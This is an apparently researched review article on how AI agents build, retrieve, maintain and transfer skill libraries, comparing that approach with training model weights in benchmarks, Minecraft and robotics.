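Unlike an agent that starts each task afresh, an agent with a growing library also receives feedback after every task, which might help even if it were never turned into skills. *ContinualSkillBench* separates the two effects. In each series of 100 tasks, the agent either starts every task afresh, keeps the history of earlier tasks with the feedback, or keeps that history and also maintains a skill library.

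With GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 on law, finance and healthcare tasks, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh start on every task | 0.469 |
| History and feedback | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and a skill library | 0.582 |

Past experience clearly helped, but writing it up as skills added nothing on average. On tasks with one exact answer, the agent did better with the skill library than with the history alone in five of six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, which another model graded against a list of criteria, it did better with the history alone in five of six. A fixed procedure may help an agent produce an answer in the required form but keep it too close to earlier solutions on open-ended tasks.

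In SkillFlow, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 62.7% with no help to 51.0% when Zhao and colleagues put the full history of earlier tasks into its prompt instead of a library. The length of the series can't explain the conflict between the two studies, because a SkillFlow family has at most nine tasks. The individual records may have been longer or more distracting, and the comparison covers only one model. A library could still be worthwhile if its skills leave out most of what a raw history contains, but these two studies don't establish when that happens.

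### From a successful run to a stored function

Most of the skills in these studies were written instructions. Two systems from 2025, Agent Skill Induction and SkillWeaver, instead store programs for tasks on websites. In the invoice example, the record of a successful run would be a series of clicks and typed text: open the billing page, enter 1 March and 31 March, press export. The model can turn this into a function by replacing the dates with an input, so the same code works for any month.

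According to Li's survey, an agent using Agent Skill Induction tests a program by running it in its environment before admitting it as a skill. Such a test, which isn't possible with written advice, can expose a missing step or the name of a button that does not exist. Zhao and colleagues cite SkillWeaver among the systems in which skills drawn from experience improved later performance.

Zhang and colleagues trace how a skill became code in their own system, CoEvoSkills. The agent must find how long a planet takes to orbit its star, correct to five decimal places, using measurements of the star's brightness, which dips when the planet passes in front. SkillsBench supplies five curated skills for this task, with 1,096 lines of text and no code. The skills describe three search methods as equally good and briefly mention that the agent should refine its first result.

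Claude Opus 4.6 began with a method that treats each dip as a box. Two improved versions were still not precise enough. The fourth version used a more realistic dip shape, searched a wide range of periods, and then searched again within 2% of the best candidate. It also tested half and double that period, because these can produce a similar pattern. The finished skill had 64 lines of instructions and 142 lines of Python in nine functions. A fresh agent with this skill passed in all five trials.

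An agent working only from written advice must write the program again each time and may introduce a new error. With stored code, it can call functions that have already worked. But the code also preserves choices made for one problem, and the five trials all repeated the task on which the system had built the skill, so they did not test whether those choices suit other problems.

### What the checks contribute

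In CoEvoSkills, one session of the model writes a skill and uses it on the task. A separate session, the verifier, sees the task, the input files and the output, but not the skill. It writes tests, and if the output fails them, it explains what probably went wrong. Once the output passes, the software runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's real test. The model learns only whether the output passed. If the output fails the real test, the verifier writes stricter tests and the cycle repeats, for up to five attempts at the real test.

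Zhang and colleagues removed parts of this system to measure what each contributes:

| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 30.6% |
| Background documents, no skills | 42.4% |
| Skills revised without the verifier | 41.1% |
| Full system | 71.1% |

The fall from 71.1% to 41.1% without the verifier shows how much a model needs a diagnosis in order to improve a skill. The version without the verifier still submitted its skills to the real test and learned whether they passed, but it got no explanation of what had gone wrong. Without those explanations, up to five rounds of revision did no better than giving the agent the background documents alone. Because the real test stayed in place, the experiment did not measure the effect of admission checks. The comparison comes from single runs, but a difference of 30 points on 85 tasks is too large to put down to chance.

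The 71.1% also doesn't measure later work, because the system scored each skill on the task it was built for, using the same test that had guided its revisions. Curated skills reached 53.5% in this experiment, but their human authors didn't get repeated attempts at the real test, so the result doesn't establish that agents write better skills than experts do. It also can't be compared directly with newer SkillsBench results, because some of the benchmark's tasks have since been replaced and others altered, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out.

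The verifier both accepted bad results and rejected good ones. In the planet task, it allowed a 1% error in the period, so a result that failed the real test passed all 15 of the verifier's tests. Later it rejected a result that was more accurate than its own estimate. OpenSkill's checks had the same two weaknesses.

Li lists admitting new skills among the stages that repeatedly prove important in research on skill libraries. The experiments with office and terminal agents are consistent with this, since wrong skills spread through SkillFlow's unchecked libraries. But none of them tested the same library on new tasks with and without an admission check, and the ablation of Voyager's judge did not isolate the check's effect either.

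### Passing skills to other models

Because these skills are files, a person can copy them from one agent to another. Zhang and colleagues gave six other models unmodified copies of the skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had written.

| Model | No skills | Skills from Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 8.4% | 50.8% |
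| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0% | 48.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9% | 43.1% |

With the skills, all six models did better than Claude Opus 4.6 had done without any. A skill folder can therefore hold much of what a particular task requires, in a form that a much weaker model can use. But Opus had developed the skills on the same tasks that the models attempted, so they received working solutions to those tasks as well as general expertise. GPT-5.2 did slightly better still, at 69.8%, with skills it had developed itself in the same way.

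The gains from transfer are much smaller on new tasks. Huang and colleagues gave all six models a spreadsheet skill based on GPT-5.4's practice runs, and each model's score rose by between 1.8 and 9.5 points. A second skill, based on practice runs by the small model Qwen3.5-9B, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. The same model had written both skills, so the difference came from the practice runs.

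The runs also suggest why a skill can suit one model and not another. With skills, GPT-5.4 put more effort into calculating and checking its results. With some skills, Qwen3.5-9B attempted more complicated spreadsheet operations, which preserved the file's structure better but failed more often.

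## What happens to a library as it grows?

A larger library covers more tasks and gives new skills more to build on, but it also makes the right skill harder to find. Models choose reliably from about 20 skills but much less reliably from hundreds or thousands, especially when several look alike. Deleting, merging and revising skills makes this easier. The experiments described below are too short to show whether an agent keeps improving as its library grows.

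### How stored skills could compound

Wang and colleagues claimed that Voyager's abilities compound because complex programs can call simpler ones. For example, the smelting function calls the function that makes a furnace. Each new skill then takes less work than it would from scratch. A library can also become more useful without such calls by covering more tasks.

Adding an entry leaves the existing entries intact, whereas training a network on new tasks can make it worse at old ones. But a stored skill helps only if the agent finds it and uses it well. For a new task, the chance of that is roughly

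c × r × u

where c is the chance that the library contains a suitable skill, r is the chance that the agent picks it, and u is the chance that the agent then uses it well. Growth raises c but tends to lower r. Suppose a library grows from 20 skills to 200, and c doubles from 30% to 60%. If r stays at 90%, the agent has the right skill for 54% of tasks instead of 27%. If r falls to 20%, it has the right skill for only 12%, and the larger library is worse than the smaller one.

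### Similar skills compete

A drop that steep occurred in a controlled test. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) measured r in artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, received a task and a list of every skill's name and description, and had to reply with the identifier of the right skill without carrying out the task. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 skills, to about 20% at 200.

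With N for the number of skills, the results fit the curve

r(N) = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how sharply accuracy falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α was about 97%, κ about 92 and γ 1.72. These values give accuracies of 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200. GPT-4o had a slightly lower κ, about 84, although it is the stronger model.

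Much of the decline came from skills that resemble each other. When all 20 skills in a library were distinct, the models chose correctly every time. Xiaoxiao Li built libraries of the same size from pairs of skills with similar descriptions but different functions, such as computing a sum and computing an average, and accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points.

The main test may overstate the practical harm. The 200 skills came from 40 categories with five templates each, so the largest library contained every template. A model that always found the right category but picked among its five templates at random would also score 20%. If two templates do nearly the same job, picking the wrong one may not matter.

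Models selected skills more accurately when they first chose a group of related skills and then a skill within it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

Yubo Li's survey places the decline in this study later, at roughly 64 to 128 skills, with 78% accuracy at 128 skills and 64% at 256. The January 2026 version of the study tested no library larger than 200 skills, so the survey may draw on a different version. *The Router Within* (2026) cites another finding, that accuracy falls with the logarithm of library size, so each doubling lowers accuracy by about the same number of points. In all of these results accuracy falls as the library grows, but they give no consistent threshold for the decline.

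### Searching tens of thousands of skills

The names and descriptions of 30,000 skills would take up three million tokens at about 100 tokens per skill, so an agent with a library that size has to search it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under progressively more realistic conditions.

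| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, and the agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| The agent searches the collection, including the curated skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| The agent searches the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
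| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's score fell 12 points before it had to search for skills. In the third condition, it had only about five skills to choose from, yet it loaded all the curated ones in 31% of runs. Having to search lowered the score by another three points. A large collection still contributes to the 12-point drop, because it supplies the plausible but wrong skills.

Without the curated skills, Claude's gain from using skills shrank to three points, which could be chance, and Qwen did slightly worse than it did with no skills. The 34,000 public skills therefore helped little on tasks that nobody had written a skill for.

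The search also missed many skills. The best method, in which the agent rephrased its queries and inspected the results, returned 65.5% of the curated skills in its top five. A single embedding search found 47%. Voyager's retrieval had reached 96.5%, but in a far smaller library.

*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that short descriptions leave out much of the information needed to find the right skill. In its pool of about 80,000 skills, the median description was 21 words long and the median body 704. The best system without special training ranked a correct skill first for 68% of 75 tasks when it could read the bodies, but for only 24% when it saw just names and descriptions. This matters for the Agent Skills format, in which the model chooses skills by their names and descriptions.

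When a model rewrote the correct skills' descriptions based on their bodies, the figure rose from 24% to 61%. Rewriting a whole registry would probably help less, because in this test the competing skills kept their old descriptions.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a smaller search system, which ranked a correct skill first for 74% of tasks. But most of the tasks needed several skills, and for those, its top ten results included all of them only 35% of the time. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) points out that even relevant skills may not work together.

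Public collections also contain many copies, which can fill the top results and push out other skills. *SkillRep* (2026) found that about 4,900 skills, or 6.3% of the smaller version of the SkillRouter pool, were near-exact duplicates. That count leaves out skills that do the same job in different words.

### Finding a skill and using it well

Zheng and colleagues gave the skills they had retrieved to four coding agents. On average, the agents completed 14.9% of tasks without skills, 27.6% with the top-ranked skill and 32.7% with all the correct skills. Perfect retrieval would therefore have added about five percentage points. Even with all the correct skills, the agents failed about two thirds of the tasks, so most failures had causes other than retrieval.

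*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) introduced SRA-Bench to measure these steps separately. The benchmark takes problems from six existing test sets, in areas such as programming and medical calculation. Its developers wrote skills for these problems and mixed them with skills collected from the web, for a total of 26,262 skills. An embedding search put 57.9% of the correct skills in its top five results, and a method from *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) raised this to 66.1%.

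Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, compared several search methods on SRA-Bench and found that only part of each improvement in retrieval carried over to correct answers. According to Yubo Li, agents on this benchmark load skills about equally often whether or not the right one is available, and whether or not they need one. *Skill-Use* (2026) therefore scores refraining from using a skill separately from recognizing a useful one and carrying it out.

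### Faults spread through calls

When skills call one another, a fault in one can break many others. Suppose a skill calls n others, needs all of them and has no faults of its own. If each of the n works with probability p, independently of the rest, the calling skill works with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each called skill works | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
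| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The number of skills that a skill depends on grows quickly with each layer of calls. If a skill calls three others and each of those calls three more, it depends on 12 skills. If each of the 12 works 95% of the time, the skill works 54% of the time.

This toy model underestimates success when skills share a weakness. If ten skills all fail only when the agent has no furnace, they fail together, so the chance that all ten work is 95%, not 60%. The model also underestimates success when a program can recover from a failed call. With one independent retry per call, ten calls at 95% succeed about 98% of the time. A simple retry often helps less than this because code tends to fail the same way again unless something has changed.

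The model overestimates how often a new skill will work when it calls old ones under conditions they have never run in, as when Voyager's shovel program runs in an oak forest. The admission check measures p under test conditions, but a program that calls the skill depends on p under the conditions where that program runs.

Correcting a shared function fixes every program that calls it, but a bad correction also affects all of them. Yubo Li notes that Shi and colleagues' Minecraft agent undoes a change if success on recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

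Code can also stop working when nobody has changed it. If the supplier in the invoice example renames its export button, the download function fails, and so does every function that relies on it. The phone agent SkillDroid rebuilds a stored sequence after repeated failures. Before changing a skill, though, an agent has to work out whether the skill is wrong or the agent made a mistake using it. Otherwise it may rewrite correct instructions.

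### Maintaining a library

Systems maintain their libraries mainly through six of the operations in Yubo Li's survey.

| Operation | Invoice example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Store a download function for a new supplier | It competes with similar skills in retrieval |
| Revise | Update the name of the export button | A case that used to work breaks |
| Merge | Replace separate functions for March and April with one for any month | Programs that call the old functions stop working |
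| Split | Separate logging in from downloading | The agent has to find and combine two skills |
| Delete | Remove the function for a supplier that has closed | Other skills may still call it |
| Re-rank | Put functions with a better record first | A rarely needed skill drops out of the results |

In two experiments in the survey, systems performed worse without library maintenance. In AutoRefine, a system tested on travel planning, turning off regular deletion and merging made the library 4.5 times as large. The pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%, and the library's utilization rate fell from 0.71 to 0.08. SkillOps completed 79.5% of household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld with maintenance and 71.9% without it.

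#### Selm

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, tested the parts of a maintenance system one at a time. Their system, Selm, stores written instructions and gives each skill a utility score based on how well the agent does when it has that skill:

new utility = (1 − a) × old utility + a × average result on the latest tasks

By default, a is 0.4. If a skill starts at 0.5 and the agent fails the first two tasks for which it retrieves that skill, the score drops to 0.3 and then to 0.18. Retrieval ranks skills by a weighted average of utility and relevance to the task. Every retrieved skill gets credit for a success, so a useless skill can get a high score if it is retrieved for easy tasks.

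A model also reviews the runs and votes skills up or down. Selm retires a skill if its utility falls below a threshold or its votes become negative, and blocks its name from returning. An updated library replaces the current one only if it scores higher on a separate set of tasks.

Hu and colleagues removed these parts in turn, using Claude Opus 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
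| Full system | 56.5% |
| Retired names can return | 50.4% |
| Retrieval ignores utility | 49.2% |
| No utility score | 46.3% |
| No test before an update | 42.5% |
| No skills | 44.3% |

Without the test, the agent scored 14 points lower, no better than with no skills at all. This large drop suggests that admission checks matter, though it comes from only one benchmark.

In a separate run with the smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the library grew from 5 skills to 10 in the first round, but the score on the selection tasks stayed at 17.5%. In the second round, Selm added two skills, retired one and voted four down, and the score rose to 30%. Adding skills is therefore not enough by itself to raise the score, though one of the two new skills may have caused the later rise. On new tasks, the model scored 36.4% with the final library of 11 skills, compared with 30.0% with no skills.

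#### SkillLens

Only part of a long skill may fit a new task. *SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides written skills into four levels, from general policies down to single actions. For each retrieved piece, a model decides whether to use it as it is, break it down further, rewrite it or skip it. In tests on finding bugs, rewriting only the pieces that needed it took 16 million tokens, while rewriting every piece took 116 million.

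Yu and colleagues report that SkillLens raised success in ALFWorld from 45.00% to 51.31%, but the first figure is the share of all tasks solved and the second is an average over six task types of unequal size, so the two are not directly comparable. The results for each type imply that SkillLens solved 70 of 140 tasks (50%), compared with 63 for the agent without skills and 66 for each of two competing library systems. With so few tasks, chance could explain the lead.

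In the same study, quadrupling the size of the starting library increased retrieval time from 18 to 59 minutes and the main model's token use by 23%. Most of the extra work therefore came from searching rather than from longer prompts.

### Does ability keep rising with size?

None of these studies shows that an agent's ability keeps rising as its library grows over a long run. Voyager's main runs lasted only 160 rounds, and SkillFlow's libraries each covered at most nine tasks. Xiaoxiao Li's libraries varied in size, but no agent built them from experience, and the collections of tens of thousands of skills did not grow. Selm's library stayed at 11 skills, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how libraries continually grow over long deployments.

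The Minecraft results are consistent with compounding, because the library helped most on long tasks that could build on earlier programs. But they cover only the early part of a library's growth, before near-duplicates and outdated code have had much time to accumulate.

Yubo Li recommends recording performance, the number of skills and retrieval quality at regular intervals, and running a version without maintenance for comparison. Even then, a rising score could come from easier tasks or extra attempts. A more direct test would be to save copies of one library at, say, 50, 500 and 5,000 skills and give each copy to the same agent, with the same new tasks and computing budget.

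## How does adding to a library compare with training weights?

Adding a skill to a library takes little data and leaves older skills unchanged. Training usually takes more data and can damage existing abilities, but it suits fast movements and details that come up in many tasks. When researchers gave models experience either as text in the prompt or as training data, the text worked as well or better overall. No one seems to have run a matching experiment with stored code.

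### How training damages earlier skills

A gradient step moves whichever weights reduce the error on the current examples, and other tasks depend on many of the same weights. A toy network with only two weights shows the problem. Its output is

output = w₁a + w₂b

where a and b are the inputs. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, so the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 solve it. In task B, a is 1, b is 0 and the right answer is 3, but the network gives 1. Because b is zero, changing w₂ makes no difference to the error on task B. Training therefore moves only w₁, until it reaches 3. The network now solves task B, but its answer to task A has gone from 2 to 4.

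The weights 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't find them because it reduces only the error on B. Mixing examples of A into the training would fix this, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Large networks have far more weights and often learn a new task while forgetting less of the old ones. Researchers call severe forgetting of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

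Agents can also lose earlier skills when they are trained on new ones. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) divides the 100 skills in Microsoft's TaskBench benchmark into five families of 9 to 40 skills and trains a model on one family after another. With each of three training procedures, the model lost the skills it had learned earlier, at least when it worked without written instructions.

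A library avoids this kind of damage because each skill has its own file, so storing a program for task B doesn't change the program for task A. Wang and colleagues therefore claim that Voyager's library reduces catastrophic forgetting. The claim is plausible, but they measured exploration, tools, distance travelled and success on new tasks, and didn't test whether the early skills still worked.

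An agent can still lose a skill in practice if retrieval stops finding it among thousands of similar ones. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with stored memories also suffer from catastrophic forgetting as their experience accumulates. A skill lost this way is easier to recover than one lost in training, because its file is still on the disk and a better search can find it. After training, the old weights are gone unless somebody saved a copy, and restoring that copy discards everything the model has learned since. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) also points out that nobody can remove a single fact from the weights the way they would delete a row from a table.

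*Route to Remember* (2026) describes a similar contrast for facts about an agent's user. A model trained on the facts recalled recent ones well but forgot them as they aged. It also failed to recognize when a fact had never been recorded. A text store did better on both older facts and unrecorded ones. The paper proposes having the trained model answer first, then checking that answer against the text.

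### Ghost in the Minecraft against trained agents

The best-known comparison of the two approaches is from 2023, when Zhu and colleagues compared Ghost in the Minecraft with two trained agents. VPT, from OpenAI, learned from videos of people playing Minecraft and then from practice in the game. DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned by trial and error over nearly 30 million steps of play. A GPU-day in the table is one graphics processor running for a day.

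| Agent | Games that ended with a diamond | Time limit per game | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost in the Minecraft | 67.5% | 10 minutes | 2 days on one machine with 32 processor cores, no GPU |
| VPT | 20% | 20 minutes | 6,480 GPU-days |
| DreamerV3 | 0.01% | 30 minutes | 17 GPU-days |

The library agent also obtained the widest range of items, with 262 kinds against 15 for VPT and 13 for DreamerV3. Training had built the goal of finding a diamond into the weights of VPT and DreamerV3, so users couldn't simply ask them for something else. Ghost in the Minecraft takes its goal as text.

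These figures overstate the advantage of adding to a library over training weights. The two days exclude the computing OpenAI had already done to train GPT-3.5 and the GPU time needed to run it whenever the agent queried it. VPT's 6,480 GPU-days, by contrast, include the training that produced most of its abilities.

The agents also had different tasks. VPT sees the screen image and has to control the mouse and keyboard. In Ghost in the Minecraft, the researchers' scripts handle perception and control, and they get better information than a player does. Simulated distance sensors locate objects at 5-degree intervals in every direction, and a three-dimensional map shows the blocks within 10 units of the character. The Ghost in the Minecraft agent also had the recipes and the wiki, whereas a trained agent has to discover where diamonds are.

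Even without its memory of plans, the agent obtained a diamond in 35% of games, more than VPT did. Without the outside knowledge as well, it obtained one in only 5%. The stored plans therefore account for only part of its lead over VPT, and the table compares two complete systems rather than two ways of learning.

Ghost in the Minecraft's own results give better evidence of learning speed. Its success rate rose from 35% to 47.5% over the first 5,000 steps of practice, which is very little experience by the standards of reinforcement learning. An agent that can already follow an instruction like "dig down to level 53" can use a plan after seeing it once, without first having to learn what digging is, as a network trained from scratch would.

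Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen. They wrote that the comparison would not be like-for-like, because Voyager relies on Mineflayer's ready-made functions and their work did not try to solve vision or motor control. They also saw the two approaches as compatible. A trained controller such as VPT could handle movement for Voyager if programs could call it.

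### Learning the mouse and keyboard

Hafner's group has since trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without any practice in the real game. It learns only from 2,541 hours of video of paid players, recorded together with their mouse and keyboard actions (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

Training has three stages. First, a network learns to predict how the picture will change after each action, which makes it a kind of Minecraft simulator, or world model. Next, it learns to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as getting an iron pickaxe, and to predict when a task has succeeded. Finally, the agent practises by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, without playing the actual game.

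Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. A version of VPT that had also never practised in the game made nothing more advanced than sticks in normal play, although it had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video. Another agent, built by training Google's Gemma 3 model to imitate the recorded players, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

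Dreamer 4's diamond rate of 0.7% is not directly comparable with the 67.5% in Ghost in the Minecraft or VPT's 20%. The VPT agent that reached 20% had practised in the game, unlike Dreamer 4, and the Ghost in the Minecraft agent never had to use a mouse. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 has to get nearly all of these actions right from the picture alone, including dragging items around the crafting menu, which Voyager does with one call to `craftItem`.

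During the test, the researchers gave Dreamer 4 a plan for reaching a diamond, in the form of a fixed sequence of prompts that led it through the intermediate tasks. The network had learned the movements itself. In Ghost in the Minecraft, a language model produced the plan, and the researchers supplied the movements.

Training also produced some transfer. In one experiment, the world model saw videos from all three parts of Minecraft, but recorded actions only from the part where players begin. Its predictions of the effects of actions in the other two parts still showed 76% to 80% of the improvement that recorded actions from all three would have given. A stored function doesn't transfer this way, because it does the same thing in a new place whether or not that still works.

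Most users don't have the hardware to train a large network. Hafner and colleagues trained networks with two billion weights on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. An agent that builds a code library needs only access to a model someone else has trained.

### Two approaches to robots

Both approaches are in active use in robotics, where nobody can look up instructions for picking up a cup. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) organises the field around the choice between weights and skills. The weights approach uses vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In the skills approach, a language model writes programs that call functions for seeing and moving, as in Code as Policies.

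Jena and colleagues' main comparison covers 77 systems, including 11 vision-language-action models and 27 systems that write code. They caution that these numbers reflect which systems they chose, not the size of each field. They mark nearly all of the vision-language-action models as unable to learn from their own experience after release, because the weights no longer change.

Most of the code-writing systems don't build up a library either. Jena and colleagues grade them by three abilities: revising a program after seeing it run, storing what worked for later tasks, and keeping several candidate programs to test against each other. Thirteen systems have none of these abilities, and only a few very recent ones, such as ASPIRE, ENPIRE and RoboClaw, have all three. Commercial practice is further behind. The robot maker Unitree runs a store where owners can download skills, but each skill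 only replays a fixed motion and can't adjust to the object in the robot's hand.

### Taking away the human-written primitives

Programs for robots look impressive when a single primitive carries out most of the task. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models program robot arms without such primitives, a kind of test that is missing for Voyager. Twelve models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other, with 100 trials of each task in each condition.

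At the easiest level, the model had high-level primitives and the exact position of every object. At the next, it had the same primitives but relied on cameras. Then Fu and colleagues replaced the primitives with the lower-level functions inside them. To lift a red cube, the program had to find the cube in the image, work out its position in space, choose a grasp and calculate the joint angles needed to bring the hand there. At the hardest level, they also removed the examples of how to use these functions.

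Average success fell at every step. Programs that wouldn't run explain only part of the drop, so the models also made mistakes about the physical task. At the hardest level, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of programs that seven of the researchers had written with the same functions. But the researchers could run and debug their programs before the test, while each model had a single try.

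Feedback made up for much of the loss. Fu and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro revise its program after seeing its output, any error messages and a written description of what had changed in the scene. With this feedback and the low-level functions, it did better than it had with the high-level primitives and only one try. Models did worse when shown the camera images directly than when given no images, so another model described the changes in words.

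They also built a small library of nine functions, which Gemini 3 Pro picked from the successful programs of all 12 models because they kept recurring and weren't tied to one task. An agent called CaP-Agent0 combined this library with the feedback and nine parallel drafts of each program. Using only low-level functions, it equalled or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The extra drafts also contributed, so this result can't be credited to the library. It also doesn't count as transfer, because the nine functions came from successful runs on those same seven tasks.

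### Code and trained policies on changed tasks

Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with three vision-language-action models on 30 further tasks, which were altered versions of tasks in a standard training set. Either two objects had swapped places or the instruction had changed, for example from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there.

Two of the trained models, OpenVLA and π0, failed almost completely in both cases. The third, π0.5, averaged 25% success when the objects had moved, slightly better than CaP-Agent0's 20%. When the instruction changed, π0.5 fell below 1%, while CaP-Agent0 reached 16%. π0.5 had apparently learned what to do in a familiar scene but made little use of the instruction. A program that names the frying pan avoids this problem, but CaP-Agent0 still failed 84% of the time when the instruction changed, so it is not reliable either.

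Trained models still have an advantage in tasks that involve contact or soft materials. Fu and colleagues credit them with impressive results in folding shirts, where a program would have to describe in advance how cloth behaves, and in tasks that combine walking with handling objects. CaP-Agent0 leaves control of movement to ready-made motion planners and uses trained networks to recognise objects. Its developers call it training-free, meaning only that they did no further training for these tasks.

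Training can also improve the model that writes the programs. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, for 50 rounds on each of three tasks, rewarding programs that worked in simulation.

| Task | Before training | After training | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulation | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulation | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulation | 30% | 93% | 100% |
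| Lift a cube, real robot | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real robot | 12% | 76% | 84% |

These gains are much too large to be chance, even with only 25 trials per task on the real robot. They carried over from simulation because the program calls the same functions in both settings, and those functions handle the differences. But Fu and colleagues trained and tested the small model on the same three tasks. They also didn't give it a library built from the same successful runs, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

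### Learning by editing programs

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) measured how well current models learn a robot task when they can change only code. The study kept the learning procedure the same and varied one part at a time, in 631 configurations of nine simulated tasks.

The comparison between models used five tasks that require precise contact, such as hanging up a tool or plugging in a USB-C connector. Each model had a library of 30 general skills in the Agent Skills format, plus some expert skills specific to each task. The model wrote a program, saw how it performed and revised it twice. The table shows success on new arrangements of the same tasks.

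| Model | First program | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 41% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 46% |

Human-written programs averaged 82%, so the best model nearly matched them after two revisions. Each revision used only a handful of practice arrangements, compared with 50 rounds of training per task in Fu and colleagues' experiment. This is a strong result for learning through code, although the expert skills had already solved much of the problem.

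Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 started at the same level, but Sonnet gained one point from the feedback and Opus gained 40. Chen and colleagues traced every line of the first programs to its source. New code made up 24% of the lines for Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting, 18% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 12% for Claude Fable 5.1, but only 4% to 7% for Sonnet, GPT-6 Astra and two other models that improved little. Those four mostly rearranged what was in the library, while the models that improved more added to it where it fell short. So how much an agent can learn with fixed weights still depends on its training.

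The form of the feedback also mattered. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 averaged 25% when it learned only how each whole attempt had ended, 36% with a report on every movement, and 52% with a report on every skill the program had called. Hanging up a tool rose from 7% with only the final outcome to 90% with a report on every skill. The robot kept missing the hook because an earlier step had misjudged the position of the ring on the wrench, but the model kept rewriting the final reach. A report on each skill exposed the earlier mistake. Packing syringes fell from 90% to 50% between the same two conditions, because the final scene already showed what was wrong.

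The syringe task also shows where programs struggle with movement. The robot had to pass a syringe 150 mm long through an opening 55 mm wide. Of 19 first programs that models wrote without expert skills, 17 carried the syringe flat over the opening or dropped it there. After feedback, the models added fixed heights and more retries. Unlike the human programmers, none of them built a general model of what the syringe might hit. On cable routing, however, every model beat the human-written program, which succeeded only 47% of the time.

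Code has a counterpart to forgetting, in which old programs survive intact but can hold an agent back when conditions change. Chen and colleagues let some agents learn first with exact positions and then with cameras, while others used cameras from the start. The first group averaged 52% across seven tasks, against 46% for the second, but the effect of starting with exact positions ranged from a gain of 84 points on threading to a loss of 47 on hanging up a tool. Agents that started this way tended to patch their early programs and keep the structure, even when it held them back by relying on precision that cameras couldn't provide.

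### The same model with stored or trained experience

Chen and colleagues did not include a trained robot policy, and the comparisons in Minecraft and in *CaP-X* change both the model and the learning method. A cleaner test keeps the model and tasks the same and changes only whether experience is added to a library or used to train the weights.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks. The tasks were divided into four groups, each sharing one setting, such as a code repository or database. The agent attempted each task 16 times and was scored before it could learn from those attempts, so the score measures how much the earlier tasks had helped.

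One version of the agent kept records of successful attempts in its prompt. Another trained a small add-on to the weights by reinforcement learning, which raised the probability of attempts that scored above their group's average.

| Setting | No learning | Weight training | Records in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% |
| Working with files through apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
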